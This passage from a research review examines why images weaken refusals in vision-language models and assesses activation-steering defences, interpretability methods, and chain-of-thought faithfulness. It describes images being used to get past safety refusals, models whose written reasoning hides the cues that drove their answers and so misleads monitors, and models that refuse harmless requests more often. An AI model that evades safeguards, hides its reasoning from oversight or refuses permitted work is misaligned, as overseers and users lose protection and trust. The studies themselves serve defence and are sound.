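where $\alpha$ sets the strength. (A later formula in the paper has a minus sign, which doesn't fit its stated aim.) One version of CMRM calculates $h_t - h_c$ separately for each request, and a cheaper version uses one direction for a whole dataset. Both change the last position's vector at every layer. These are the results for the first version, with unsafe answers counted on VLSafe and the last two columns measuring ordinary performance:

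| Model | Unsafe, text only | Unsafe with image, before → after | LLaVA-Bench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 61.5% → 3.2% | 79.2 → 77.3 | 68.0 → 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 31.8% → 0.8% | 89.7 → 89.6 | 73.1 → 72.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 57.1% → 1.5% | 92.3 → 91.4 | 66.7 → 66.1 |

The less resource-intensive version left slightly more unsafe answers (between 1.9% and 5.4%). Doubling the strength to 2 pushed the vectors past those for text and damaged the models' answers.

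CMRM also worked on blank images, but that is a weak test. If the original image is already the meaningless one, then $h_o = h_c$, and at $\alpha = 1$ the corrected vector is $h_t$, the state that already produced refusals. The photographs are a better test, but CMRM removes the whole shift at once, so its success doesn't show which part of the shift mattered.

### ShiftDC removes only the safety part

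Zou and colleagues tried to isolate that part. They made a text version of each image request by replacing the image with a caption, then trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate on text. On the image versions, the same probes classified about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

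The safety direction $s$ is the average vector for safe text requests minus the average for unsafe ones. The shift caused by an image is $m = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{text}}$, the difference between the vectors for the image version and the captioned version. ShiftDC projects $m$ onto $s$ and subtracts the result:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Suppose the first coordinate measures apparent safety and $s = (4, 0)$. The model represents a harmful request at (−2, 1) in text and at (1, 4) with an image, so $m = (3, 3)$. The projection of $m$ onto $s$ is (3, 0), and ShiftDC subtracts it, moving the image version to (−2, 4). The request now appears as unsafe as it did in text, and the second coordinate, which might carry visual detail, is unchanged. If a blank image shifts the same request by (2, 2), CMRM moves the image version to (−1, 2), which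 changes both coordinates.

For harmful requests that the model answered, the average shift had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the safety direction, compared with below 0.2 for those it refused. This fits the explanation, but the last position's vector may already reflect the model's decision to answer, so the shift could be partly a result of that decision.

The next table gives the share of MM-SafetyBench requests that got an answer the researchers counted as harmful. It covers two of the benchmark's image formats, plain generated pictures and a harder format. MM-Vet measures ordinary visual ability.

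| Model | Text only | Plain pictures, before → after | Harder format, before → after | MM-Vet, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% → 38.0% | 70.5% → 43.6% | 30.5 → 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% → 30.1% | 58.4% → 34.6% | not given |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% → 40.5% | 72.4% → 44.6% | 20.4 → 20.5 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% → 37.1% | 69.7% → 46.2% | 33.9 → 33.7 |
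| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% → 43.0% | 76.4% → 46.1% | 40.9 → 39.7 |

In three of the five models, harmful answers were slightly less common with plain pictures than with text alone, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The effect also varied by topic. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain pictures raised the rate of harmful answers about hate speech from 8.7% to 19.5% but lowered it for malware from 59.6% to 18.8%.

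The repair was uneven across topics, which the overall averages don't show. For LLaVA-1.5-7B in the harder format, the average for the eight topics reported in detail fell from 53% to 10%. If all thirteen topics count equally, the average for the other five must have stayed near 97%.

After the correction, every model in the table gave fewer harmful answers than it had in text alone. The captions might explain this improvement, which goes beyond restoring text-only behaviour. ShiftDC's formula sets the corrected vector's safety coordinate to exactly that of the captioned version, and the model is given the request when it writes the caption, so the caption may make the danger more explicit. An earlier defence called ECSO, which also turns images into captions, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers in the harder format to 48.8%, achieving most of the reduction that ShiftDC did in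 lowering it to 43.6%. But ECSO also cut the model's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 25.4, so ShiftDC's clearer advantage is that it keeps the model's visual ability.

ShiftDC rarely caused false alarms on harmless inputs (the largest increase was 1.6 points). But those inputs came from ordinary visual benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

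### How much of the shift concerns safety?

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the average shift caused by harmless images and a refusal direction found from text alone. They did this at three layers in each of five models, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B. The similarity was positive in all 15 cases, with a mean of 0.35. They interpret this as images pushing the model's state partly from refusal towards compliance. But at a cosine of 0.35, only about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction.

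They then removed the average image shift while the models answered, much as CMRM does. Removing it at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals from 16% to 62% on 63 requests that the model had refused in text. Removing a random direction of the same length left the rate at 16%. Removing the image shift worked clearly better than removing a random direction in 13 of the 15 cases, so the benefit doesn't come merely from disturbing the model.

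In the audit's comparison of defences, removing the image shift raised refusal rates by 22 points on average and subtracting the text-based refusal direction raised them by 17, though results varied widely between models. These figures don't directly compare CMRM with ShiftDC. The audit calls the text-based direction "CMRM-like", but CMRM itself uses the image shift. The audit also subtracted a vector of the same length in both cases, whereas ShiftDC subtracts only the part of each request's shift that lies along the safety direction.

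How refusals are scored matters even more. Yin and colleagues counted a refusal only if the first generation step matched a list of refusal phrases. By this measure, 11% to 32% of answers with images were refusals, but when they used a language model as the judge, the range was 81% to 95%. The average gain from removing the image shift also fell, from 41 points with the phrase list to 8 with the judge. Some answers counted as compliance may therefore be refusals that don't use the listed phrases. ShiftDC's results also rely on refusal keywords, while CMRM's come from a language-model judge.

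Zhang, Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that the refusal mechanism still works when an image is present. They used safe and refused text requests to find a direction in each model's internal state, then pushed the state along it for 50 harmless image requests per model. Refusal rates rose to between 68% and 92% across LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. The rates were at most 8% when the researchers pushed equally far in the opposite direction, and at most 18% when they pushed at a right angle.

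They also estimated a boundary, the distance along this direction at which a typical harmless request starts to trigger refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests were past the boundary for text, but only 43% of harmful image requests were past the boundary for images. For Llama-3.2-Vision, the figures were 89% and 52%. The direction carried over from text to images, as ShiftDC assumes, but the researchers had to estimate the boundary separately for each. An image therefore seems to change both where the state starts and how far it must move to trigger refusal.

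### Is the sign of danger misplaced or too weak?

Zou and colleagues found that a probe retrained on image requests was only about 65% accurate, which a simple shift doesn't explain. If an image moved every request by the same amount, safe and unsafe requests would remain equally far apart, and the retrained probe should still be about 90% accurate. Images must also have brought the two groups closer together or mixed them, so part of the safety failure may come from evidence of danger that never reaches the last position in a usable form.

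*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) similarly proposes that, in Qwen2-VL, dangerous content in the visual tokens doesn't reach the region that the language model associates with unsafe text, and that the signal fades from layer to layer. Its defence strengthens the signal in only 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024), Liu, Nie and colleagues added a second connector to LLaVA-1.5-7B to extract signs of risk from the image. This helped raise the model's average safety score from 6.39 to 8.18 on a benchmark scored by GPT-4. They also fine-tuned the language model, so the improvement doesn't show that missing risk signals were the problem.

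A weak signal of harm can't explain why a blank image affects LLaVA so much, since all the harmful content is in the text. That explanation is more plausible when the image contains part of the request, as in MM-SafetyBench. Safety training that includes images can increase the separation between harmful and harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), such training moved harmful requests to locate something in an image from 0.23 to 0.56 along Qwen3-VL's refusal axis, but harmless ones only from 0.15 to 0.25.

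### An image can also make refusal more likely

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attached the same blank image to every request and found that it affected models differently, sometimes in opposite directions. The table shows how often each model refused harmless requests that sound harmful, and how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Refuses harmless requests, text → blank image | Complies with harmful requests, text → blank image |
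|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

Adding the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests by 39 points. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised refusals of the harmless requests by about 30 points in three separate runs. The two earlier generations of Qwen showed no significant change. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL without any outside filter, so at least in this case the extra refusals come from the model. Safety training that included images may have caused them, but the experiment can't show this because it looks only at the models' answers.

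A blank image hardly affected Qwen2.5-VL, but the model refused far fewer requests in Zhang, Li and colleagues' test, where the images carried part of the meaning. Although the two studies used different requests, the comparison suggests that this model refuses less because of the image's content or the accompanying wording, not the mere presence of an image.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

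The second explanation mostly refines the first. In both, the refusals survive in the language model, but an image moves the state away from where they take effect. The two differ on whether the rest of the shift, outside the safety direction, also matters.

Researchers could test this with harmful requests written entirely in text and paired with a blank image. They would split each request's shift into the part along the safety direction and the remainder, then remove each part separately. If ShiftDC's explanation is right, removing the safety part should restore refusals, and removing the remainder should have little effect. If distance from text matters instead, removing the remainder should also help, perhaps more, since it seems to make up most of the shift.

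*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) gives some evidence that the distance between image and text vectors matters. It reduced that distance during LLaVA-1.5's pretraining and improved safety by up to 16.3% without any safety data. But doing so may also have reduced the shift along the safety direction, which would fit ShiftDC equally well.

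*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) starts from a steering rule that could provide another test of whether images shift harmful requests to the safe side. The rule strengthens refusal when a request's vector already points along the refusal direction, and strengthens acceptance otherwise. If images do cause this shift, the rule should make the model more likely to answer harmful requests unless something corrects the shift first.

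Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for testing ShiftDC's explanation, because its weights are open and a blank image makes it more cautious. If the explanation is right, that image should shift the model's activations towards refusal, the opposite of what Zou and colleagues found in LLaVA. If the activations shift towards compliance even as refusals rise, the safety direction can't be what controls refusal in that model.

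## How far can the explanations themselves be trusted?

Explanations of both kinds of misalignment are only as reliable as the methods used to produce them. Probes and the logit lens can find information the model never uses and miss information it does use. Attention maps can highlight image patches that hardly affect the answer. Patching provides better evidence because it measures an effect, but its results depend on the comparison the researcher chooses. A model's own written reasoning is the easiest explanation to get but is especially unreliable about visual cues.

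### What has a probe learned?

Suppose a linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's vectors correctly predicts the colour of a piece of fruit in 90% of new photographs. The probe may be detecting the colour itself, or it may be detecting the type of fruit and giving the colour it memorised for that type, such as yellow for bananas or green for limes. Each vector has 4,096 entries, so the probe has more than enough parameters to memorise these pairings.

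A control task measures how accurate a probe could be by memorising alone. The researcher gives each kind of fruit an arbitrary label, such as "A" for bananas and cherries and "B" for limes and plums, then trains the same type of probe to predict the labels. The model shouldn't encode these labels, so the probe can predict them only by recognising the fruit and memorising its label. If the probe scores 55%, where chance is 50%, memorising probably can't explain the 90% for colour. If it scores 85%, the colour result is much weaker evidence that the model encodes colour.

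A control task won't catch every false cue. A probe meant to detect green apples may detect leaves instead, and ruling this out requires pictures in which colour and leaves vary separately. VELens, the probe for attribute evidence, has a similar weakness. Its classifier gets only one number per layer for each attribute, so it can memorise little, but a banana's vectors may favour "yellow" whatever colour the banana is.

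Neither check shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. Zhang's probes for the Visual Insensitivity Gap, for example, detected blur that the model could safely ignore. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues cite Belinkov's 2022 review on misleading probes as one reason to prefer methods that intervene on the model.

### Attention and influence

The objection that attention weights need not track influence goes back to work on text models, notably by Serrano and Smith (2019). Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, apply it to images. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they can split it exactly into a part from the visual tokens and a part from the text. They define the effect of each part as the change in the answer's score $\ell$ when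 they switch that part off:

$$\Delta^{\text{vis}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta^{\text{txt}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0)$$

The first number in each bracket is 1 if the visual part is on and 0 if it is off, and the second does the same for the text part. The head's visual reliance is the visual effect's share of the total, ignoring signs:

$$\mathrm{VRI} = \frac{|\Delta^{\text{vis}}|}{|\Delta^{\text{vis}}| + |\Delta^{\text{txt}}|}$$

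A head could give 80% of its attention to the image but have a visual reliance of only 20%. This would happen if switching off its visual part changed the score by 0.1 and switching off its text part changed it by 0.4, since 0.1/0.5 is 20%. Reliance can be this much lower than attention if the vectors the head copies from the image are small or contain nothing relevant to the question.

Cheng and colleagues compare attention and influence for every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B as the model produces a single "Yes". One example can show that the two measures differ, but not how often. The researchers also estimate the effects from gradients instead of switching off each part in turn, so the effect sizes are approximate.

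They add that the image's share of attention can rise just because the text's score falls. Suppose the image and the text have total scores of 2 and 8 before softmax divides them by their sum. The image gets 20% of the attention. If the text's score falls to 4, the image gets 33%, although it matches the query no better than before. The attention head does then copy more from the image, but the increase doesn't show that it has found better visual evidence, so Cheng and colleagues are only partly right to call such changes spurious.

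Another problem is attention sinks, which are positions that attract a lot of attention but carry little relevant information. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that a few uninformative patches dominated the average attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B and of BLIP, an older model that uses cross-attention. An average map would therefore draw a reader's eye to the background. The register tokens in Neo and colleagues' experiments may be similar, and replacing them hardly changed LLaVA's answers.

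Patching identified a small set of LLaVA heads that mattered across all of Golovanevsky and colleagues' tasks. These heads gave the dominant image patches less attention than usual and spread the rest fairly evenly. The researchers conclude that the heads suppress outliers and, unlike some of BLIP's heads, don't link words to objects in the image. Patching supports the claim that the heads matter, but the account of what they do is based on attention maps. A head that attends evenly to the whole image could still, for example, copy information about an apple.

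### What the logit lens misses

The logit lens compares a visual token with the model's output vocabulary. This comparison is natural just before the model chooses a word, but less so for an image patch in an early layer. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compares visual tokens with words in context.

LatentLens runs about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and saves the vectors of individual words at several layers. For each visual token, it then finds the saved vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns the words and phrases they came from. For a patch showing a church tower, it might return "clocks" from the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks".

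In most tests, Krojer and colleagues joined three language models to three vision encoders and trained only the connectors. The table shows the share of visual tokens judged interpretable, averaged over layers, for the pair on which the logit lens did best and the three on which it did worst. The tuned lens adds a trained correction to the logit lens at each layer.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
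|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |

The advantage also appeared in models that other groups had trained. LatentLens made 55% to 62% of visual tokens interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

This is partly because visual tokens enter the language model already resembling text vectors from its middle layers, often around layers 8 to 16. The logit lens also tends to predict the next word instead of naming what a patch shows. In an image of written text, LatentLens labeled one patch "couch" while the logit lens gave "potato", presumably completing "couch potato".

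The percentages depend on a generous definition of "interpretable". A language model (GPT-4o in the first version of the paper, GPT-5 later) judged each token from the image with the region marked and the five best-matching words. A token counted if at least one word was related to the region, even loosely, or named something elsewhere in the picture. To check GPT-4o, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4% of them. This check was not independent, because the researchers were evaluating their own method, but it also covered results from the competing lenses.

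One of their experiments suggests how much the judge's leniency might matter. They trained a connector only to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. The judge still accepted roughly 40% of its visual tokens, mostly because of a few generic words such as "background" and "upper". The judge doesn't accept everything, since the figure was about 12% after 100 steps of ordinary caption training. Giving the judge words retrieved for a different photograph would show how many matches are coincidental.

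The same judge scored both LatentLens and the logit lens, so even with a stricter judge, LatentLens would probably find content that the logit lens misses. A low logit-lens score is therefore weak evidence of a representation failure. The logit lens may also be why Neo and colleagues found so few object names in Qwen2-VL-2B. If VELens misses evidence for the same reason, it will count some utilisation failures as representation failures. Even if no visual token favours "knife" under the logit lens, a visual token may still contain something knife-like that helped the model invent a knife.

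Krojer and colleagues haven't tested whether the content LatentLens finds affects the model's answers, so a LatentLens description, like a successful probe, may identify content the model doesn't use.

### Noise or a matched picture?

Activation patching copies a value from a normal run into a corrupted one, so the result depends on the type of corruption. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two types in text models. One adds random noise to the vectors of important words. The other swaps a word for a similar one, which gives an ordinary sentence with a different right answer.

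In one task, the model had to complete a sentence by choosing the right name from two. Adding noise to a single word lowered the average probability of the right name from 48% to 13%. But noise can also put the model into a state it would never reach with real text, so some components may appear important because they respond to the abnormal input. Swapping the word for another real word avoids this. It also provides a natural wrong answer, so we can measure the right answer's lead over it.

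Golovanevsky and colleagues built a similar test for images. They paired photographs that differed in one labelled fact, such as a puppy on grass and a goat on grass, or a happy face and an angry one. They then asked the model a question with two options, copied internal values from one run to the other, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

In both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using matched pictures highlighted MLPs in the early and middle layers, while using random noise highlighted only the last MLP layer. A researcher who used noise alone could conclude that the earlier MLPs did little for the task. The comparison uses heat maps, so it doesn't give a single figure for how much the two results differ.

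Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer matched pictures to noise partly because the results resemble those from swapping words and agree with earlier studies of language models, which also found that middle layers matter. These similarities show only that the results fit expectations, not that they are correct. A better argument for matched pictures is that noise can make a component look important merely because that component favours "yes" for any clear picture. If both pictures are clear, the component has the same value in both runs, and patching it has no effect.

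Matched photographs differ in more than the fact being tested, since the puppy and the goat are on different patches of grass in different light. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that the encoders are robust to such differences. They also used an image generator to change one thing in a picture, such as what a man was sitting on, and got a similar pattern in BLIP. But generated edits can introduce flaws such as extra fingers, so neither method isolates one fact perfectly.

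This matters for the "hallucination pathway" proposed by Liu and colleagues. They added noise to every visual token, so some of the components they found may carry general information about whether the image is clear. Repeating the experiment with the object erased from the image would test this. *V-SEAM* already makes targeted edits like this, using annotations of objects and their relations to decide what to change. It then ablates attention heads after the patching.

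### The model's own account

Many models can write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. A step in this reasoning can misdescribe the picture, or it can be true but have little to do with why the model chose its answer.

Checking the final answer won't reveal either failure. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that models can reach correct answers through steps that the image doesn't support, and can also answer wrongly when the image supports their steps. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find small differences between two images. It reports some cases where the models missed the difference and others where their written reasoning didn't match what they had perceived.

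Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning reports the real cause of its answer by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) did this in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using 12 models and 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. The text cues included a hint naming an answer, and the image cues included a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and a change in which object was on the left. They counted how often the reasoning gave the cue as a reason among the questions where a cue changed the answer.

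Ordinary models and models trained on examples of reasoning almost never mentioned the cues. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as QVQ-72B and Gemini 2.5, mentioned them much more often. But even these models mentioned image cues less than text cues, and hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the objects' positions.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also looked at biases that models had picked up in training. When classifying birds as water birds or land birds, models cited the background in 41% to 94% of cases. When judging whether a celebrity's hair was blond, eleven of the twelve models never cited gender and the other cited it 1% of the time, although blond hair is more common among the women in that dataset.

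Despite the striking contrast, gender may have affected few answers. The models were at most 10 points less accurate on photographs that went against the gender pattern than on the others, and one model was slightly more accurate on them. For the birds, the largest gap was 64 points. If a model ignored gender when judging most of the photographs, leaving it out of those explanations would be accurate. There were also no matched pairs of faces to show which answers gender had changed.

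### Naming a cue and still following it

A model that mentions a misleading cue may still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked four models for the colour of a polygon and added marks to the image that pointed to a wrong answer. They then added a text hint pointing to the same answer. The table includes only scenes that the model got right without cues.

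| Model | Scenes | Followed the cue, image only → image and text | Followed it without naming any cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |

In three of the models, the explanations mentioned the cues more often while the answers got worse. When given both cues, Qwen3.5-9B named at least one in all 48 scenes but still followed the wrong suggestion in half of them. A monitor that checked only for unmentioned cues would have scored this as an improvement.

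Qwen2.5-VL made 49 errors when given both cues, and it mentioned only the text hint in 35 of the explanations. The text alone may have determined some of those answers, so leaving out the marks may not always have been misleading. But when the marks were the only cue, they changed 44 of the 50 answers, and the model mentioned them in only four of those cases.

Asking the model to be more open didn't reliably help. With both cues present, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of wrong answers that didn't mention a cue fell from six to zero, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the total rose from 54 to 62, and only two of those 62 answers acknowledged a cue.

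Longer reasoning may make the problem harder to notice. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 18 models with misleading text. The reasoning-trained models mentioned the text more often, but their long, fluent explanations could appear to rely on the image when the models were following the text. The other models mentioned the text less explicitly, but their shorter explanations revealed inconsistencies with the image.

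### Removing an object that mattered

Planted cues are artificial, so *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed an ordinary object from each image instead. It measured how much the answer probabilities changed and whether the explanations mentioned the object. It tested eight open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-38B. Reasoning written before the answer didn't reliably reflect which objects affected the probabilities. It could omit an object whose removal changed them a lot and mention one whose removal changed them little.

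The paper's simpler score counts a failure only when removing the object changes the top answer and neither explanation mentions the object. If removing the object changes 5% of answers, a model whose explanations never mention it still scores 95%. The more informative score is the correlation between the size of the probability shift and whether the explanations mention the object.

On that measure, explanations written after the answer did better than reasoning written before it. This is surprising if the earlier reasoning helps produce the answer, but the test may put that reasoning at a disadvantage. The model writes new reasoning for the edited image, and any change in wording could also shift the probabilities. Using the same reasoning with both images would separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the wording.

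In a manual check of 141 examples, the image edit and its description were correct in 88%. Running images through the editor without removing anything caused smaller shifts than removing an object, so editing flaws don't explain the whole effect.

### Which models does this cover?

Most of the evidence about model internals comes from open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, especially the LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL and Gemma families. Among the few studies of larger models, Pang and colleagues probed Qwen3-VL-32B, Zou and colleagues changed the internal state of LLaVA-1.6-34B, and Krojer and colleagues applied LatentLens to Molmo-72B.

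Findings from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. LatentLens made only 33% to 35% of visual tokens interpretable in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, well below its results for the 7-billion-parameter models from those families. But size can't be the only reason, because the figure for Molmo-72B was 78%.

How a model was trained can also affect whether an explanation method works. When Krojer and colleagues kept the language model frozen, visual tokens often still had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their starting vectors halfway through its layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. A method that relies on visual tokens barely changing could fail on a model like this. Some components are hard to interpret even in a small model. For example, some transcoder features in Gemma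 3-4B have no single meaning.

Probing and patching require access to a model's internal values, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore tested o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 only through their outputs, and OpenAI provided a summary of o4-mini's reasoning instead of the full text. The safety tests of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used only the models' written outputs. These results show that some of the same failures occur in closed models, but not that the failures have the same internal causes. Developers could probe and patch their own models, but it's unclear whether any has published evidence of this kind about visual errors in a 2026 frontier model.

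## Do the explanations lead to repairs that work?

If an explanation correctly identifies where a failure begins, changing the model at that point should reduce errors. But fewer errors don't by themselves confirm the explanation, because many changes help for unrelated reasons. For example, OPERA and summary-guided decoding rely on opposite views of condensed text, and both could work.

A repair supports an explanation only if it changes the part of the model that, according to the explanation, causes the misalignment, and works better than the same change made elsewhere. The benefit also can't come merely from a change in how often the model answers "yes".

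### A shift in how often the model says "yes"

Suppose a model answers questions about 50 objects that are in a picture and 50 that are not. It says "yes" to 45 of the present objects and 15 of the absent ones, so it gets 45 + 35 = 80 answers right. After a repair, it says "yes" to 41 present objects and 9 absent ones, and gets 41 + 41 = 82 right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but recall falls from 90% to 82%.

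A researcher could check whether the repaired model is better at telling present objects from absent ones by raising the original model's threshold for "yes" until it also says "yes" 50 times. If the original model's accuracy is then also 82%, the repair has not improved this ability. Turning down the proposed "hallucination pathway" has not passed this kind of check, because the number of real objects the models missed rose by at least as much as the number they invented fell.

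Shu and colleagues compared several repairs on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. One repair, LogicCheckGPT, asks the model follow-up questions and checks whether its answers are consistent. On POPE's adversarial split, it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.0% but lowered recall from 89.7% to 74.7% and increased the time per input from 1.27 to 51.5 seconds. The share of absent objects that the model confirmed fell from about 34% to 5% (calculated from these figures), which more than offset the lower recall.

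Much of that gain may not require a repair, though. Yin, Si and Wang (2025, *The Mirage of Performance Gains*) tested the same model on the same split with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, and got 83.6% accuracy and about 76% recall without any repair. Different prompts or decoding settings had apparently already made the model say "yes" less often. And LogicCheckGPT works only with the model's answers, so it doesn't test any explanation of what happens inside the model.

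### Does contrastive decoding reduce hallucination?

Yin and colleagues were studying contrastive decoding. Its best-known version, Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), compares the model's scores for the real image $v$ with its scores for a distorted copy $v'$:

$$z_{\text{VCD}} = z(v) + \alpha\,\big(z(v) - z(v')\big)$$

This is meant to penalise words that come from the language prior. But on yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answered "no" when given the distorted images. Suppose "no" leads by 1 with the real image and by 3 with the distorted one. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new lead is 1 + (1 − 3) = −1, and the answer becomes "yes". The same switch could happen with many clear pictures, whether or not they contain the object.

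As a control, Yin and colleagues built a sham repair that changes every close decision to "yes". The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's COCO questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

| Split | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 76% | 2% |
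| Random | VCD | 88.6% | 85% | 8% |
| Random | Sham repair | 89.6% | 84% | 5% |
| Adversarial | Greedy decoding | 83.6% | 76% | 9% |
| Adversarial | VCD | 81.9% | 85% | 21% |
| Adversarial | Sham repair | 83.6% | 84% | 17% |

VCD is meant to prevent invented objects, but here it made LLaVA answer "yes" to more questions about objects that weren't in the image. Accuracy on the random split improved only because LLaVA had been answering "no" too often. The sham repair was more accurate than VCD on both splits. VCD didn't help with captions either. Under greedy decoding, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

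VCD can look better when researchers compare it with sampling, which picks words at random according to their probabilities. VCD includes a rule that discards any word whose probability is below a fraction $\beta$ of the top word's. In one example, LLaVA gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that isn't there. Sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

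Yin and colleagues added this rule to ordinary sampling, without the contrast, and tested LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and Qwen-VL-Chat on another image collection. Averaged over the three models and three splits, the rule raised accuracy by 1.4 points and the full VCD raised it by 2.0. By these averages, the rule accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain, though Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all of it.

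*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tests the contrast more directly. It finds that the shift in the model's scores carries no information about whether a question leads to a hallucination at any layer, including those where the object's presence is already readable. It also attributes the gains in free-form text to the rule that discards unlikely words.

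VCD's gains are therefore poor evidence that language priors cause hallucinations. But its failure doesn't refute that explanation, since a poorly targeted repair can fail even if the explanation is right.

### Turning down the text inside attention heads

Causal Route Gating (CRG) is a more targeted repair. Cheng and colleagues built it on their split of each attention head into an image part and a text part. CRG looks for heads where the two parts push in opposite directions. For example, if the image part lowers the score of "yes" by 0.1 and the text part raises it by 0.4, the head supports "yes" even though its image part opposes it. In such cases, CRG multiplies the text part by a factor between 0 and 0.5. If the image part supports "yes" and the text part opposes it, CRG uses a milder factor, between 0.5 and 1. In both cases, it changes only the heads that rely least on the image.

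The gradient estimates of each part's effect seem accurate enough for this purpose. When Cheng and colleagues switched off individual parts on 50 POPE questions, the estimates had the right sign for both the image and the text in 87% of the cases they checked.

The caption results are promising. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%. Recall of real objects stayed about the same (77.3% before and 77.8% after), and the captions became slightly longer, so the improvement didn't come from shorter or less complete captions.

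On adversarial POPE, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4%. Judging by the accuracy and F1 scores, recall rose from about 73% to 80%, while "yes" answers about absent objects fell from 15% to 12%. A simple shift towards "yes" or "no" can't produce both improvements, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B accuracy | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, no repair | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
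| Cheng and colleagues, CRG | 90.3% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, greedy decoding | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| Yin and colleagues, sham repair | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

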